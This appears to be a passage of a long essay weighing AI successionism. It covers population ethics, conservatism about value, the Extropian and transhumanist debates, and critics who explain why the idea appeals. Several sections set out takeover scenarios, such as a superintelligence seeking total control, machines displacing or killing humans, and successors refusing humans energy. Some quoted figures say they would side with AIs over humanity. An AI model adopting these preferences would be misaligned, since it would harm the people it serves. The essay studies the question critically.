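The total view treats a good life that never begins as a loss, but few people mourn the children a couple decided not to have. Person-affecting views explain this by holding that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people."

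On this view, the 1,920 billion units of welfare give us no reason to create the successors, because nobody misses out if we don't. But the human children people decide not to have don't miss out either. The view therefore rebuts Shiller's claim that we should replace ourselves, but it gives us no reason not to.

A strict version also implies that we have no reason to spare the people of 2200 from the floods if a cleaner policy would mean that different people lived instead. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict version for that reason, and suggest that we might give extra weight to people who already exist without ignoring everyone else. That is a sensible compromise, but if the extra weight is fixed, enough happy machines could still outweigh the people who already exist.

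A peaceful ending might still be worse for the last humans. Handfield cites the philosopher James Lenman, who likened the prospect of extinction to the disappointment of a couple who had planned a family and find that they cannot have one. A generation with no successors also has many of its projects cut short. Some generation must be the last, because the stars will eventually burn out, but Handfield argues that postponing the end still benefits the people who would otherwise have been last. The delay passes the disappointment on to a later generation, but those people lose nothing by it, because without it they would never have existed. Every generation therefore has a reason to put off the end, at least as long as its descendants' lives are worth living.

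The strength of this reason depends on whether artificial successors could take over the projects. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they could supply the "collective afterlife" that gives meaning to much of what we do. This seems right for some projects. A physicist who hopes that somebody will finish her theory may not mind if a machine does it. A doctor who has spent thirty years on childhood leukaemia will feel differently, since there will be no children to cure, and a poet who writes in Welsh may want readers who learned the language from their grandmothers.

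### Three views of extinction

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct and sorts the possible judgments into three positions. All agree that each death in a catastrophe that kills everyone makes matters worse, but they differ on whether humanity's absence afterward is also good or bad. On an equivalence view, it is neither, because the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct. On a further-loss view, it is a loss in addition to the deaths. On a pro-extinctionist view, it is an improvement on a world with humans.

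The peaceful ending separates these positions more clearly than a catastrophe does:

| Position | People die out peacefully and leave nobody | People die out peacefully and leave happier successors |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Bad, perhaps extremely bad | Bad only if something of value disappears with us |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than our survival | Depends on what was wrong with our survival |

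An equivalence theorist finds little wrong with a wholly voluntary end to humanity because it wrongs nobody. One woman does no wrong by deciding against having children, and if everybody freely makes the same decision, nobody gains a new complaint. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result from T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. If the end of humanity has no involuntary bad effects on living people, none of them has grounds for rejecting a principle that allows it. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but still thinks the likely ways for humanity to die out would be horrifying.

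This position is humane, but it has the surprising implication that a peaceful end to humanity that leaves a bare planet is no worse than one that leaves a flourishing civilization. It also doesn't account for the regret many people feel about the bare planet, even when told that nobody suffered. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

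Its conclusion also applies only if everyone chooses to stop having children. If ten thousand people kept having children and their number doubled every twenty-five years, they would have about ten billion descendants after five centuries. If people keep the right to have children, as Shiller allows, humanity will probably not die out by choice.

Even many pro-extinctionists would not welcome Shiller's plan. Benatar, who considers every birth a harm, would object to creating 960 billion new beings unless they never suffered at all. Someone who wants humans to disappear for the sake of forests and whales would not want machines to pave over the land. Shiller himself argues in a footnote for clearing the Earth of all animal life because wild animals suffer so much, an idea he considers about as plausible as replacing humans.

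Further-loss theorists have to say what would be lost if humanity disappeared. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. If what matters is that someone happy comes after us, machines would be adequate successors, and very good ones on the total view. Further-loss theorists who think the survivors must be human need to explain why.

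### Valuing what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant the kind of attachment people have to an old college or a painting. He argued that if you melt down a fine statue to make a slightly finer one and feel no regret, you have treated the first as a mere container for beauty. The total view similarly treats people as containers for welfare, since it tells us to replace one person with another whenever the second would have more of it.

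The peaceful ending destroys no human being, so Cohen's argument has to apply to humanity as a whole, including its languages, jokes and ways of bringing up children. Extending it this way seems fair, because people who care about a language want others to go on speaking it and would regret its loss even if nobody had killed its speakers.

Cohen did not think the bias was absolute, and he called it "an expensive taste". Someone who would keep an old hospital instead of building a slightly better one should still give it up for one that saves 240 times as many patients. If the figures in the table are even roughly right, Cohen's bias might slow humanity's replacement but not stop it.

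Ralf Bader (2013), in his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, found a deeper problem with giving things a bonus in value because they already exist. Suppose humanity is worth 100 plus a bonus of 20, while its successors would be worth 110. Replacement would lose 120 and gain 110, so we should refuse it. But once the successors existed, they would get a bonus too, which might raise their value to 132. People would then have to be glad of a change they had been right to oppose. Bader suggested replacing the bonus with the idea that existing things have a status we must respect.

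Jacob Nebel develops a view of this kind in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). He thinks Cohen's version covers too much, since we have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation if we could have a nicer one. In his version, we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and would benefit from continuing to exist. A successor we never create loses nothing, because coming into existence would not have made things better for it. This avoids Bader's puzzle and explains well why a new baby does not make up for the death of a grandfather.

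It is less clear that survival can be good for a species, apart from its members. Nebel is inclined to think that works of art and ecosystems can fare well or badly, but he doesn't insist on it. He also notes that some things, such as a song or a chalk drawing on a pavement, are no worse for ending. Perhaps humanity, like a song, should stop when it is finished. But a composer decides where a song ends, and nobody has been able to say when humanity should end.

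Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how a consequentialist can account for many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. On this account, a perfect copy of a medieval bridge is worth less than the original because no pilgrims ever crossed it. Similarly, humans descend from the people who painted the caves at Lascaux, and machines would not. That history gives humanity something its successors could never have, but a consequentialist would still weigh it against the value those successors would add.

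Samuel Scheffler begins with what people already care about. He asks us to imagine living out our natural lives knowing that everyone else will die thirty days after we do. In another case, everyone becomes infertile. Most of us would find much of what we do less worth doing, even though neither prospect shortens our own lives. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that there is "a very specific sense" in which humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

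In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) lists four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to continue. The value of our activities often depends on people who come later. Many of us love humanity. Much else that we value, such as singing and family celebrations, would end with it. And later people give our work its point and depend on us for their existence, so we owe them something in return.

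Greaves, reviewing the book, objects that most of this describes our feelings without justifying them. If someone asks why we should care about humanity's future, replying that we love humanity doesn't help much, because he can ask why we should love it. She suspects that the justification is broadly utilitarian after all, and that future people matter and decent people notice this. If she is right, happy machines would matter too, and we could learn to love them.

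Her objection is strong if Scheffler was trying to persuade someone who doesn't care. But few people can justify their love for their children to a stranger either, and it is not irrational to want those children to live. Scheffler's account is also a problem for Shiller, who recommends replacement only if it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If people would find their work, songs and family traditions hollow without human heirs, they would lose much more than the prospect of a comfortable old age suggests. Shiller could still answer that millions of happy generations would outweigh a few sad ones.

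All these arguments leave open how many people there should be. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts maximizing happy lives with the idea that sustaining humanity is the right response to its final value, the value it has for its own sake. James Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against adding such a value to the welfare of future lives. If Frick's idea is right, we have a reason to keep humanity going, but it doesn't require eight billion of us, just as saving the giant panda doesn't require having as many pandas as possible. Philosophers also disagree about what "humanity" means, a difficulty Finneron-Burns raises in *'Humanity'*. If the capacity to reason and love is what has final value, the successors would carry it on.

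### Jonas and the duty to keep responsibility in the world

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a different reason for preserving humanity. Human beings are the only creatures we know of who can be responsible for what they do. Without them, there might be nobody in the universe who could recognize a duty. Jonas therefore thought our first duty was to make sure such beings continue to exist. This duty isn't owed to the unborn, who have no claim to be born, so it doesn't depend on humanity's end being worse for anyone.

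On its own, this argument might favour the successors. If they can make promises, feel guilt and look after the weak, there will still be responsibility in the world after we have gone, and possibly more of it. Jonas doubted that a machine could do these things. He thought that purposes belong to living things, which must take in food to stay alive and so have something at stake, while a machine has only the purposes that people give it. That conclusion seems hasty, since a future machine might also have to work to keep itself going, and it is hard to see why a promise should bind only those who need food.

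Jonas's rule about gambling is more useful. He argued that a person may risk her own life, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity, however large the prize. His rule forbids replacing humanity on a 1 percent chance that the machines are conscious, which the total view would have us do. The rule may be too strict in general, since almost any powerful technology carries some tiny risk to humanity. But it is sound for a replacement that nobody could reverse, because if the machines turned out to feel nothing, no one would be left to notice the mistake.

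### Favouring human children

Someone may accept that the machines would be happier and still want humanity to continue because it is her own species. Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones like this, which depend on our attachments and need not move an impartial observer. We accept such reasons in ordinary life when a couple has a baby even though their richer, more patient neighbours would probably have a happier one with the same money.

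Partiality is easiest to defend before the successors exist. People who go on having human children take nothing from machines that nobody has built, just as the couple's decision takes nothing from a child whom the neighbours never conceive. Favouring humans becomes much harder to justify once 960 billion conscious machines are alive, because it may mean refusing them energy they need to survive.

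Shulman and Bostrom observe that states already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. They share Singer's worry about appeals to group loyalty, and they add that favouring those close to us might not mean favouring humans. If we may give more to those who share our lives, a digital colleague of twenty years might have a stronger claim on our help than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

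Handfield expects that partial and impartial reasons will eventually conflict. If our descendants' lives ever became bad enough, it would be better on impartial grounds for the species to end, but the people alive then would still have strong personal reasons to carry on. He calls this possibly tragic. In Shiller's scenario, the conflict would arise even though human lives were good.

### Leaving humans a small share

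Most of these arguments assume that we have to choose between humanity and its successors. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a technologically advanced civilization:

- Humans get everything.
- The super-beneficiaries, their name for minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, get everything.
- The super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

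On the total view, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may also be more than 90 percent as good as the first, because such a civilization would be so rich. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If the successors captured the Sun's whole output, a 0.01 percent share would be nearly two billion times that amount, and few people would have any use for the rest.

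Keeping humanity would hardly affect its successors. If an artificial mind's welfare depends on how long it can run, and each gives up 0.01 percent of its running time, each loses about 53 minutes a year. So even if creating them would be wonderful and their welfare counts as much as ours, that is not a case for getting rid of us. Shiller comes close to admitting this when he says we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities, in reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity.

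This seems to be the best reply to the case for peaceful replacement, because it doesn't depend on which theory of welfare is right. If the total view is true, the world loses very little by keeping humans. If Cohen, Scheffler or Jonas is right, keeping them preserves something nobody could restore. And if the machines have no feelings, humans will still be there to enjoy being alive.

### When sharing fails

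The reply depends on the successors being enormously rich. Just 0.01 percent of the resources humanity has today would support about 800,000 people. That might satisfy someone who wants the species to survive, but if 8 billion people are already alive, nearly all of them would go without support. Total resources would have to grow ten-thousandfold before the same share could support everyone at today's level. Until then, a decent life for everyone would require a much larger share.

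A strict believer in the total view would reject the compromise even then. The share that supports eight billion people could support 960 billion artificial minds, so each unit of human welfare would still mean giving up 240 units of theirs. That loss looks tiny only relative to the whole civilization. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise largely because we might be wrong about ethics and because it avoids conflict, but someone completely certain of the total view would have to ignore the first reason. Such certainty would be unreasonable, given what the view implies about the barely happy crowd, but a machine might be built to have it.

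The arrangement could also fail because of principles that most people now accept. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income from a fund that can support eight billion people. If 960 billion digital minds are entitled to the same income, each share falls to less than a hundredth of what a person needs to live. If they can vote, humans make up less than 1 percent of the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom think societies could fairly limit how fast digital minds copy themselves, since we would surely limit human births if parents could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. The same limits would have to apply to humans in the long run, because a population that keeps doubling will outgrow any fixed share of resources.

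Someone would also have to uphold the bargain once the successors were stronger than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds want to protect humans and to pass this wish on to the minds they design. They compare humans to minorities that people think it right to protect despite the expense, such as white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino example is not reassuring, because poachers have killed all but a handful of northern white rhinos.

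Some people will object to designing minds that consent to the arrangement, just as they would object to parents who altered an embryo to make a grateful child. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral choice. That is a fair answer if the minds are otherwise free and lead excellent lives, but it would be a bad one if their makers used it to justify a race of contented servants.

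These difficulties are a reason to settle the terms before creating the successors. Until the successors exist, people can limit how fast they will multiply and guarantee humans a share of the energy without taking anything from anyone. If humans wait until a trillion conscious machines need that energy, they will be asking for a privilege that the machines can refuse.

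## Transhumanists who rejected the conclusion

Many of the Extropians intended to become posthumans, so they did not expect to bargain with posthumans for a share of the future. They agreed with Moravec that humanity would not last in its present form, but they wanted technology to carry living people into the posthuman future and saw no reason to make way for something else.

### More's principles

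Max More, who founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Morrow in 1992, was born Max O'Connor. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he chose his new surname to express his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

*The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Moravec could have written the same sentence, and More put *Mind Children* on his reading list, though he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it. But More also wrote that Extropians seek to become better than they are "while affirming our current worth". The two claims are compatible, just as a medical student can know that being a student is temporary and her welfare still matters while she is one.

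More allowed Extropians to improve other people only by voluntary means, and he rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole". That rules out treating living people as something to use and discard. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) had asked the mailing list to criticize a draft that raised the number of principles from five to seven. He replaced an earlier principle that praised the free market with "open society", which opposed dangerous concentrations of coercive power.

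His principles also conflict with the young Yudkowsky's plan to let a superintelligence settle what matters. More contrasted practical optimism with faith, by which he meant confidence that an outside force such as God or the state will solve our problems. He also wrote that Extropians "accept no final intellectual authorities". He would have wanted the right to refuse a superintelligence's decisions even if it were sensible to trust its greater knowledge, just as patients who trust their surgeon can still refuse an operation.

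### A surge instead of a Singularity

Max More explained his doubts about a sudden Singularity in a comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson's 1998 collection. Hanson also invited Moravec and Minsky, but neither sent a comment. Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen who did, warned readers that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". None of the other twelve said they would side with "Them".

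Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would eventually build an AI as intelligent as a human. But humans are already that intelligent, he argued, and cognitive scientists had not worked out how to go further. An AI that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so its effects would spread gradually. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

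More's comparison with cognitive scientists now looks weak. Programs can prove research-level theorems, and a laboratory can run ten thousand copies of a program, which it can't do with its best researcher. He partly allowed for this, granting that millions of fast minds working together would make impressively swift progress. His point about the physical world has held up better so far, since robot housekeepers are still not widely available.

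The speed of the change matters morally because people need time to change along with the technology. If superintelligence develops over decades, a woman of thirty might improve her health, then her memory and her ability to reason, and still have a say in what happens, but if it arrives in an afternoon, she will depend on whatever somebody else has built.

Vinge expected a faster transition than More did, but wrote in his replies to the commenters that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He feared a sudden leap during an arms race, in which two countries took ever greater risks because each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win. He also distrusted his own sympathy for Yudkowsky's comment, which presented the Singularity as both good and almost inevitable. Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not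 they were true.

Bostrom's comment addressed a different reason for indifference, the claim some people made that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom wrote that if this were true, we would have no reason to try to make that world turn out well, because we could not foresee the effects of our actions. Even someone who cared a great deal about people might then stop trying to protect them. Bostrom thought the claim was false because he expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it.

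### To become something better

In July 1999, den Otter told the list that creating a superintelligence and hoping for its kindness was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager "to throw themselves at the mercy of some machine". Another member, paul (1999), agreed in *IA vs. AI*, where "IA" stood for intelligence amplification, or making existing human minds more capable.

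Den Otter argued that a superintelligence would see humans as possible competitors and want total control. More replied in *Re: IA vs. AI* that, by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children grow up to compete with them. He would welcome a richer and better educated Africa, since its people would produce more ideas and goods for everyone. He added that a superintelligence might likewise gain from helping humans upload, because it would have more partners to trade with. He did not think total control was desirable, "even if it were me who had that total control".

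Den Otter answered that a mind able to expand at will would never need partners, since it could build more of itself. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with den Otter about most things, wrote, "No argument here." They had found a weakness in More's argument. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1950 as in 1900, but by 1950 many farmers had replaced their horses with tractors, which did the work more cheaply. If humans were in the horses' position, a superintelligence might gain more by taking their land than by trading with them.

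More accepted that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, so he did not rely on trade alone. He thought people should be able to face them "from a position of strength", and therefore preferred improving human minds to building independent superintelligences. He distinguished himself from Moravec and, if he had read him correctly, from Yudkowsky, writing that he had "no interest in being superceded by something better" and wanted to "*become* something better".

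Enhancement differs from replacement because the existing person survives to benefit from it. If a woman of sixty takes a treatment that restores her memory and eventually lets her do mathematics beyond any present human, she is there to enjoy it. If a company instead builds a machine that does the same mathematics, and the machine's descendants kill her, the world has the mathematics but she has lost everything. Anyone who judges the future only by how capable its minds are will see no difference between these outcomes.

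Yudkowsky replied that if he expected uploading to arrive before AI, he would be "a big uploading fan" and treat AI as a toy. But he also said it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, which plainly mattered to More.

### The Declaration and "Transhumanist Values"

In early 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more respectable in universities. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) set out transhumanism's basic principles. Its 22 authors included More, Bostrom, den Otter and the artist Natasha Vita-More.

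The draft in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998) opened with the prediction that technology would radically change humanity. In *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Bostrom proposed that transhumanists should "advocate the well-being of all sentience", whether in humans, animals, artificial minds or extraterrestrials. On 8 April, *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998) announced that a version was online. Later editors also made reducing existential risks an urgent priority. The 1998 text could not have used the term "existential risks", which Bostrom introduced in 2002.

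Concern for all sentient beings rules out indifference to human suffering, but it doesn't rule out replacing humans with a larger number of happy machines. Opposing existential risk may not rule that out either, because Bostrom's definition might not cover a future in which conscious machines kill all humans and then flourish.

Bostrom defended people's interests more firmly in his 2005 essay "Transhumanist Values". He thought transhumanism's central aim was to explore ways of living, feeling and thinking that our biology now puts out of reach. This would require technological progress and safety from existential disaster. He added that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it was not enough for only some people to do the exploring.

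Bostrom asked readers to imagine that someone instantly and painlessly killed every human and replaced them with six billion new people very much like them. The world might be just as happy and intelligent as before, but he thought we should strongly resist the exchange, because six billion people would die against their will. "Human beings are not disposable," he wrote. For similar reasons, he wanted as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, instead of new posthumans taking their place.

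Bostrom's example shows that having equally good successors is not enough to make killing people acceptable, and Moravec's comparison with children could show at most that our successors would be as good as us. The example can't refute a utilitarian who thinks that much happier successors would be worth the deaths.

Bostrom also explained why posthuman goods might already matter to us. He borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. A boy who hates opera may therefore have a reason to learn about it. Similarly, people can pursue posthuman pleasures for their own benefit as humans, without preferring posthumans to themselves. The young Yudkowsky, by contrast, had been willing to serve a good that might have no connection with anything people would ever want.

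In his history of the movement, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists and their conservative critics agree that it would be "a moral atrocity and a crime" for posthumans to murder or enslave humans. He added that we could regard it as a crime against humanity to build a machine capable of destroying the human race without first studying the risks carefully and putting adequate safeguards in place.

### Torres's objection

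Torres's complaint about wide definitions of "humanity" also applies to transhumanists. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* gives Torres's distinction between terminal extinction, in which Homo sapiens dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. A transhumanist can be content with terminal extinction while dreading final extinction.

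Torres's main example is Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism did not worry him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, but he denied that anyone faces this choice.

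These remarks show that Yudkowsky could accept a future without humans. They don't establish Torres's further claim that our species would die out even if people built a superintelligence they could control. In another conversation that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky doubted whether it would be ethical to have human children once parents could have transhuman ones, but he saw the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains. Anyone who made that choice would remain human, perhaps for a very long time.

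Torres's objection can also apply to gentler writers who did not promise that there would always be human beings. Max More called humanity transitory, and Bostrom accepted that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile.

They could reply that voluntary change by individuals is not replacement. Suppose everyone in a village leaves for the city over forty years, each in search of a better life. The village disappears, which may be sad, but nobody has wronged the villagers. If a mining company had driven them out instead, they would have a serious complaint.

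The reply depends on whether people can refuse. More wrote that we should decide for ourselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same", and Bostrom thought it would be morally unacceptable to impose one standard on everybody. But if employers come to expect memory implants, a clerk who refuses one may lose her job even though no law requires her to have it. The sociologist James Hughes has proposed a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would do more to make enhancements safe and available to all. That would help people who can't afford an implant, but a clerk who doesn't want one would need other help, such as an income that doesn't depend on having it.

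Enhancement can also change someone so much that it begins to look like replacement. Vinge could imagine living for ten thousand years, but thought that to live for a million he would have to become "something much, much greater", and he did not object to that. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, admitted that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". Bostrom answered that a person can gain a good deal of intelligence and health without ceasing to exist, if she keeps most of her important memories, activities and feelings.

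It is unclear whether anyone would survive a million years of improvements. But if the changes are voluntary, a person can stop at any point and stay as she is. People would not have that choice in Moravec's scenario, where machines take their planet.

If everyone freely accepted enhancement, Homo sapiens might still disappear. Torres, who wants us to value our species as an end in itself, could reasonably consider this a loss. More's principles don't show otherwise, because they protect individuals and leave the future of the species to their choices.

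### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event and openly sides with the transhumanists against Yudkowsky.

Max More stressed the danger of not using artificial general intelligence. He said that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that such an AI could help prevent it. In 1999 he had preferred improving human minds to building independent superintelligences. He now puts more emphasis on what AI could do for people, but his reason is still that he wants existing people to live.

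That is a good reason to develop AI, but a weaker reason to hurry. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom put deaths worldwide at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. Even if a powerful AI would prevent all of them, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than it would let die, as long as the delay cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion of us by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

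Yudkowsky's position has changed much more. In July 1999, den Otter called his approach nearly suicidal. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity. He now wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied a ban. According to Mindplex, he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. He regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers can't see how today's systems work inside.

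This position is close to that of his old opponent, den Otter. Den Otter had written, "If you're going to play God, better have His power," and had wanted nobody to experiment with strong AI until people had become posthuman themselves.

The others' present views are harder to compare with their old ones, because Mindplex credits several arguments only to "other participants". Some of them recommended many imperfect layers of protection instead of waiting for perfect safety, as well as defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. This would be consistent with Sandberg's 1998 view that superintelligence was unlikely to give one group unlimited power, since competing groups would be developing it too. But it is unclear from the account whether he argued for this approach.

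*The Transhumanist Manifesto* (Vita-More, 1983, last revised 2020) treats ageing as a disease and well-being as essential. In the debate, Vita-More said "We're not aligned" after telling the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

They disagreed about whether AI would kill everyone, but Mindplex reports nobody arguing that this would be acceptable. The article borrows Moravec's phrase and calls AIs "our mind children", but expresses hope that humans will live alongside them in peace.

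## Explanations of why the argument appeals to its supporters

Unlike More and Bostrom, some writers wrote cheerfully about the end of humanity. They may simply have found the arguments convincing. But people also believe ideas because they find them comforting or grew up with similar ones, and critics have offered both kinds of explanation.

### The promise of heaven

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil retold an old religious story in scientific language, according to the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, promised that God would soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. The faithful would then live forever in a new kingdom, in glorified bodies. Geraci calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium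 on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features:

1. The world is divided, in this case between mind and body.
2. Believers feel alienated, because their bodies make them slow to learn and then die.
3. A glorious new realm of computation is coming.
4. People will enter it as transformed beings, by uploading their minds.

Moravec also divided mind from body. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he wrote of an "uneasy truce between mind and body" that breaks down at death, when our genes live on in our relatives but much of what we have learned is lost. In the ancient texts, however, the struggle is between good and evil, and Moravec did not think the body was wicked. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he even concluded that an uploaded human would need at least a simulated body, because people who float in a dark, silent tank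 begin to hallucinate after twelve hours.

Another explanation, alienation from the body, fits less well than it first appears to. Geraci quotes Moravec's complaint that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of death. But in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, Moravec (1998) blamed modern life instead. He contrasted a traditional village with Manhattan, and a stone axe with a microprocessor, and wrote that culture had changed too fast for our biology, so it was no surprise if we found "the stretch uncomfortable". That discomfort might just as easily make someone want to return to village life.

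Moravec's new realm, described at the end of *After Life*, is a civilization that spreads out from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind". He estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the atoms of one solar system could store a million trillion trillion cities of a million people each. God judges the dead in Revelation, but survival in Moravec's cyberspace depends on earnings, not virtue. It is a market, with banks and with agents who work on commission, and those who can't earn enough to pay for their memory and computing time "eventually shrink and disappear" or merge with others.

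The transformed beings seem to be the closest parallel with Christian belief, except that Paul's believers can enjoy their new bodies without ceasing to be human. St Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise in imperishable bodies, and Moravec's surgical patient wakes in a "shiny new body of the style, color, and material of your choice". But Moravec compared a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a diving suit, plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would have to replace its mental processes with programs bought from AIs, until it was "in no sense" still human.

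Geraci and Robinson find another parallel in the order of events. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. Moravec expected humanity to have a long, comfortable retirement before the machines took the planet.

A resemblance doesn't show that one thing caused the other, since people everywhere fear death and may invent similar hopes independently. Moravec did tell Platt that he was raised Catholic and now thought about resurrection somewhat as the early theologians had. But he had rebelled against the Church as a teenager and may have noticed the likeness only later.

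Geraci's better evidence comes from Japan, where followers of Shinto see something sacred in objects as well as people. When Japanese factories first brought in robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies for them and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that "robots have the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci contrasts this welcome with the Western hope of leaving the body behind, and concludes that a country's religion affects what its people want from robots. His conclusion is plausible, but Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Geraci says that scholars need much more data and have no idea how India's religions might affect robotics there.

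His account explains the wish to upload much better than it explains indifference to human welfare. People who believe in an apocalypse expect the faithful to be saved, so their belief gives them no reason to think that their own survival doesn't matter. Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, argues that the account also has shortcomings once race is considered alongside religion.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion around a "Godhead" based on AI. Most people who build AI don't belong to such a religion, but they have a more immediate reason to want a comforting story.

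### The builder's discomfort

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tried to explain why the view spreads in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post from October 2025. Memetics is the study of why some ideas spread and others die out.

Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that we might lose control of minds far more powerful than ours, yet they continue their work. This is uncomfortable, because hardly anyone wants to be the villain. Kulveit draws on a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. He treats a conflict between two of a person's beliefs as another kind of error the brain tries to reduce. People keep recombining old ideas, and the combinations that relieve the discomfort tend to spread, whether or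 not they are true.

Kulveit expects a successful combination of ideas to let builders see themselves as heroes, their work as being on the right side of history and the future as good. For example, an engineer who fears that her work may end humanity can keep working with an easy mind if she decides that AIs are our children, that nobody can stop them from coming and that they will be worth more than we are. Kulveit thinks this view, successionism, is less common than other justifications, such as that the risk is low or that it's better for good people to build AI first.

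He adds that chatbots may spread the idea. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can make its users want to protect it, and people who feel protective towards AIs may be more willing to believe that AIs deserve to inherit the Earth.

If Kulveit is right, successionism should be most common among people close to the leading AI companies, and should become more common as AI improves. But even if a survey found this, there would be other explanations. People who admire machines are more likely to take jobs at these companies, and people who work with AI every day may have learned something about it that others haven't.

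Moravec does not fit the theory well. He first published his argument in 1978. A year later, after a decade of work, his robot could cross a room three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet, so he can hardly have needed to soothe his conscience about ending humanity. Yudkowsky, too, was urging people to hasten the Singularity before he had an institute to help him do it. But Kulveit wants to explain why the idea spreads, not who thought of it first, and he lists Moravec's "mind children" among the old ideas that people now reuse.

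The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. He thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit agreed that he could have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people like believing in AI catastrophe partly because they feel they possess a secret. A third complained that nearly everyone interested in memetics wants a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so has little interest in running experiments.

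Kulveit's post includes no experiments. He defended using successionism as his example by saying that it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discussed. He concluded that something else must explain its appeal. That is a reason to look for a psychological cause, but it doesn't show that he has found the right one. Shiller's case for peaceful replacement also shows that a philosopher can reach a similar conclusion by argument.

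### How many researchers agree

Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of how many AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity, and the large surveys measure other things.

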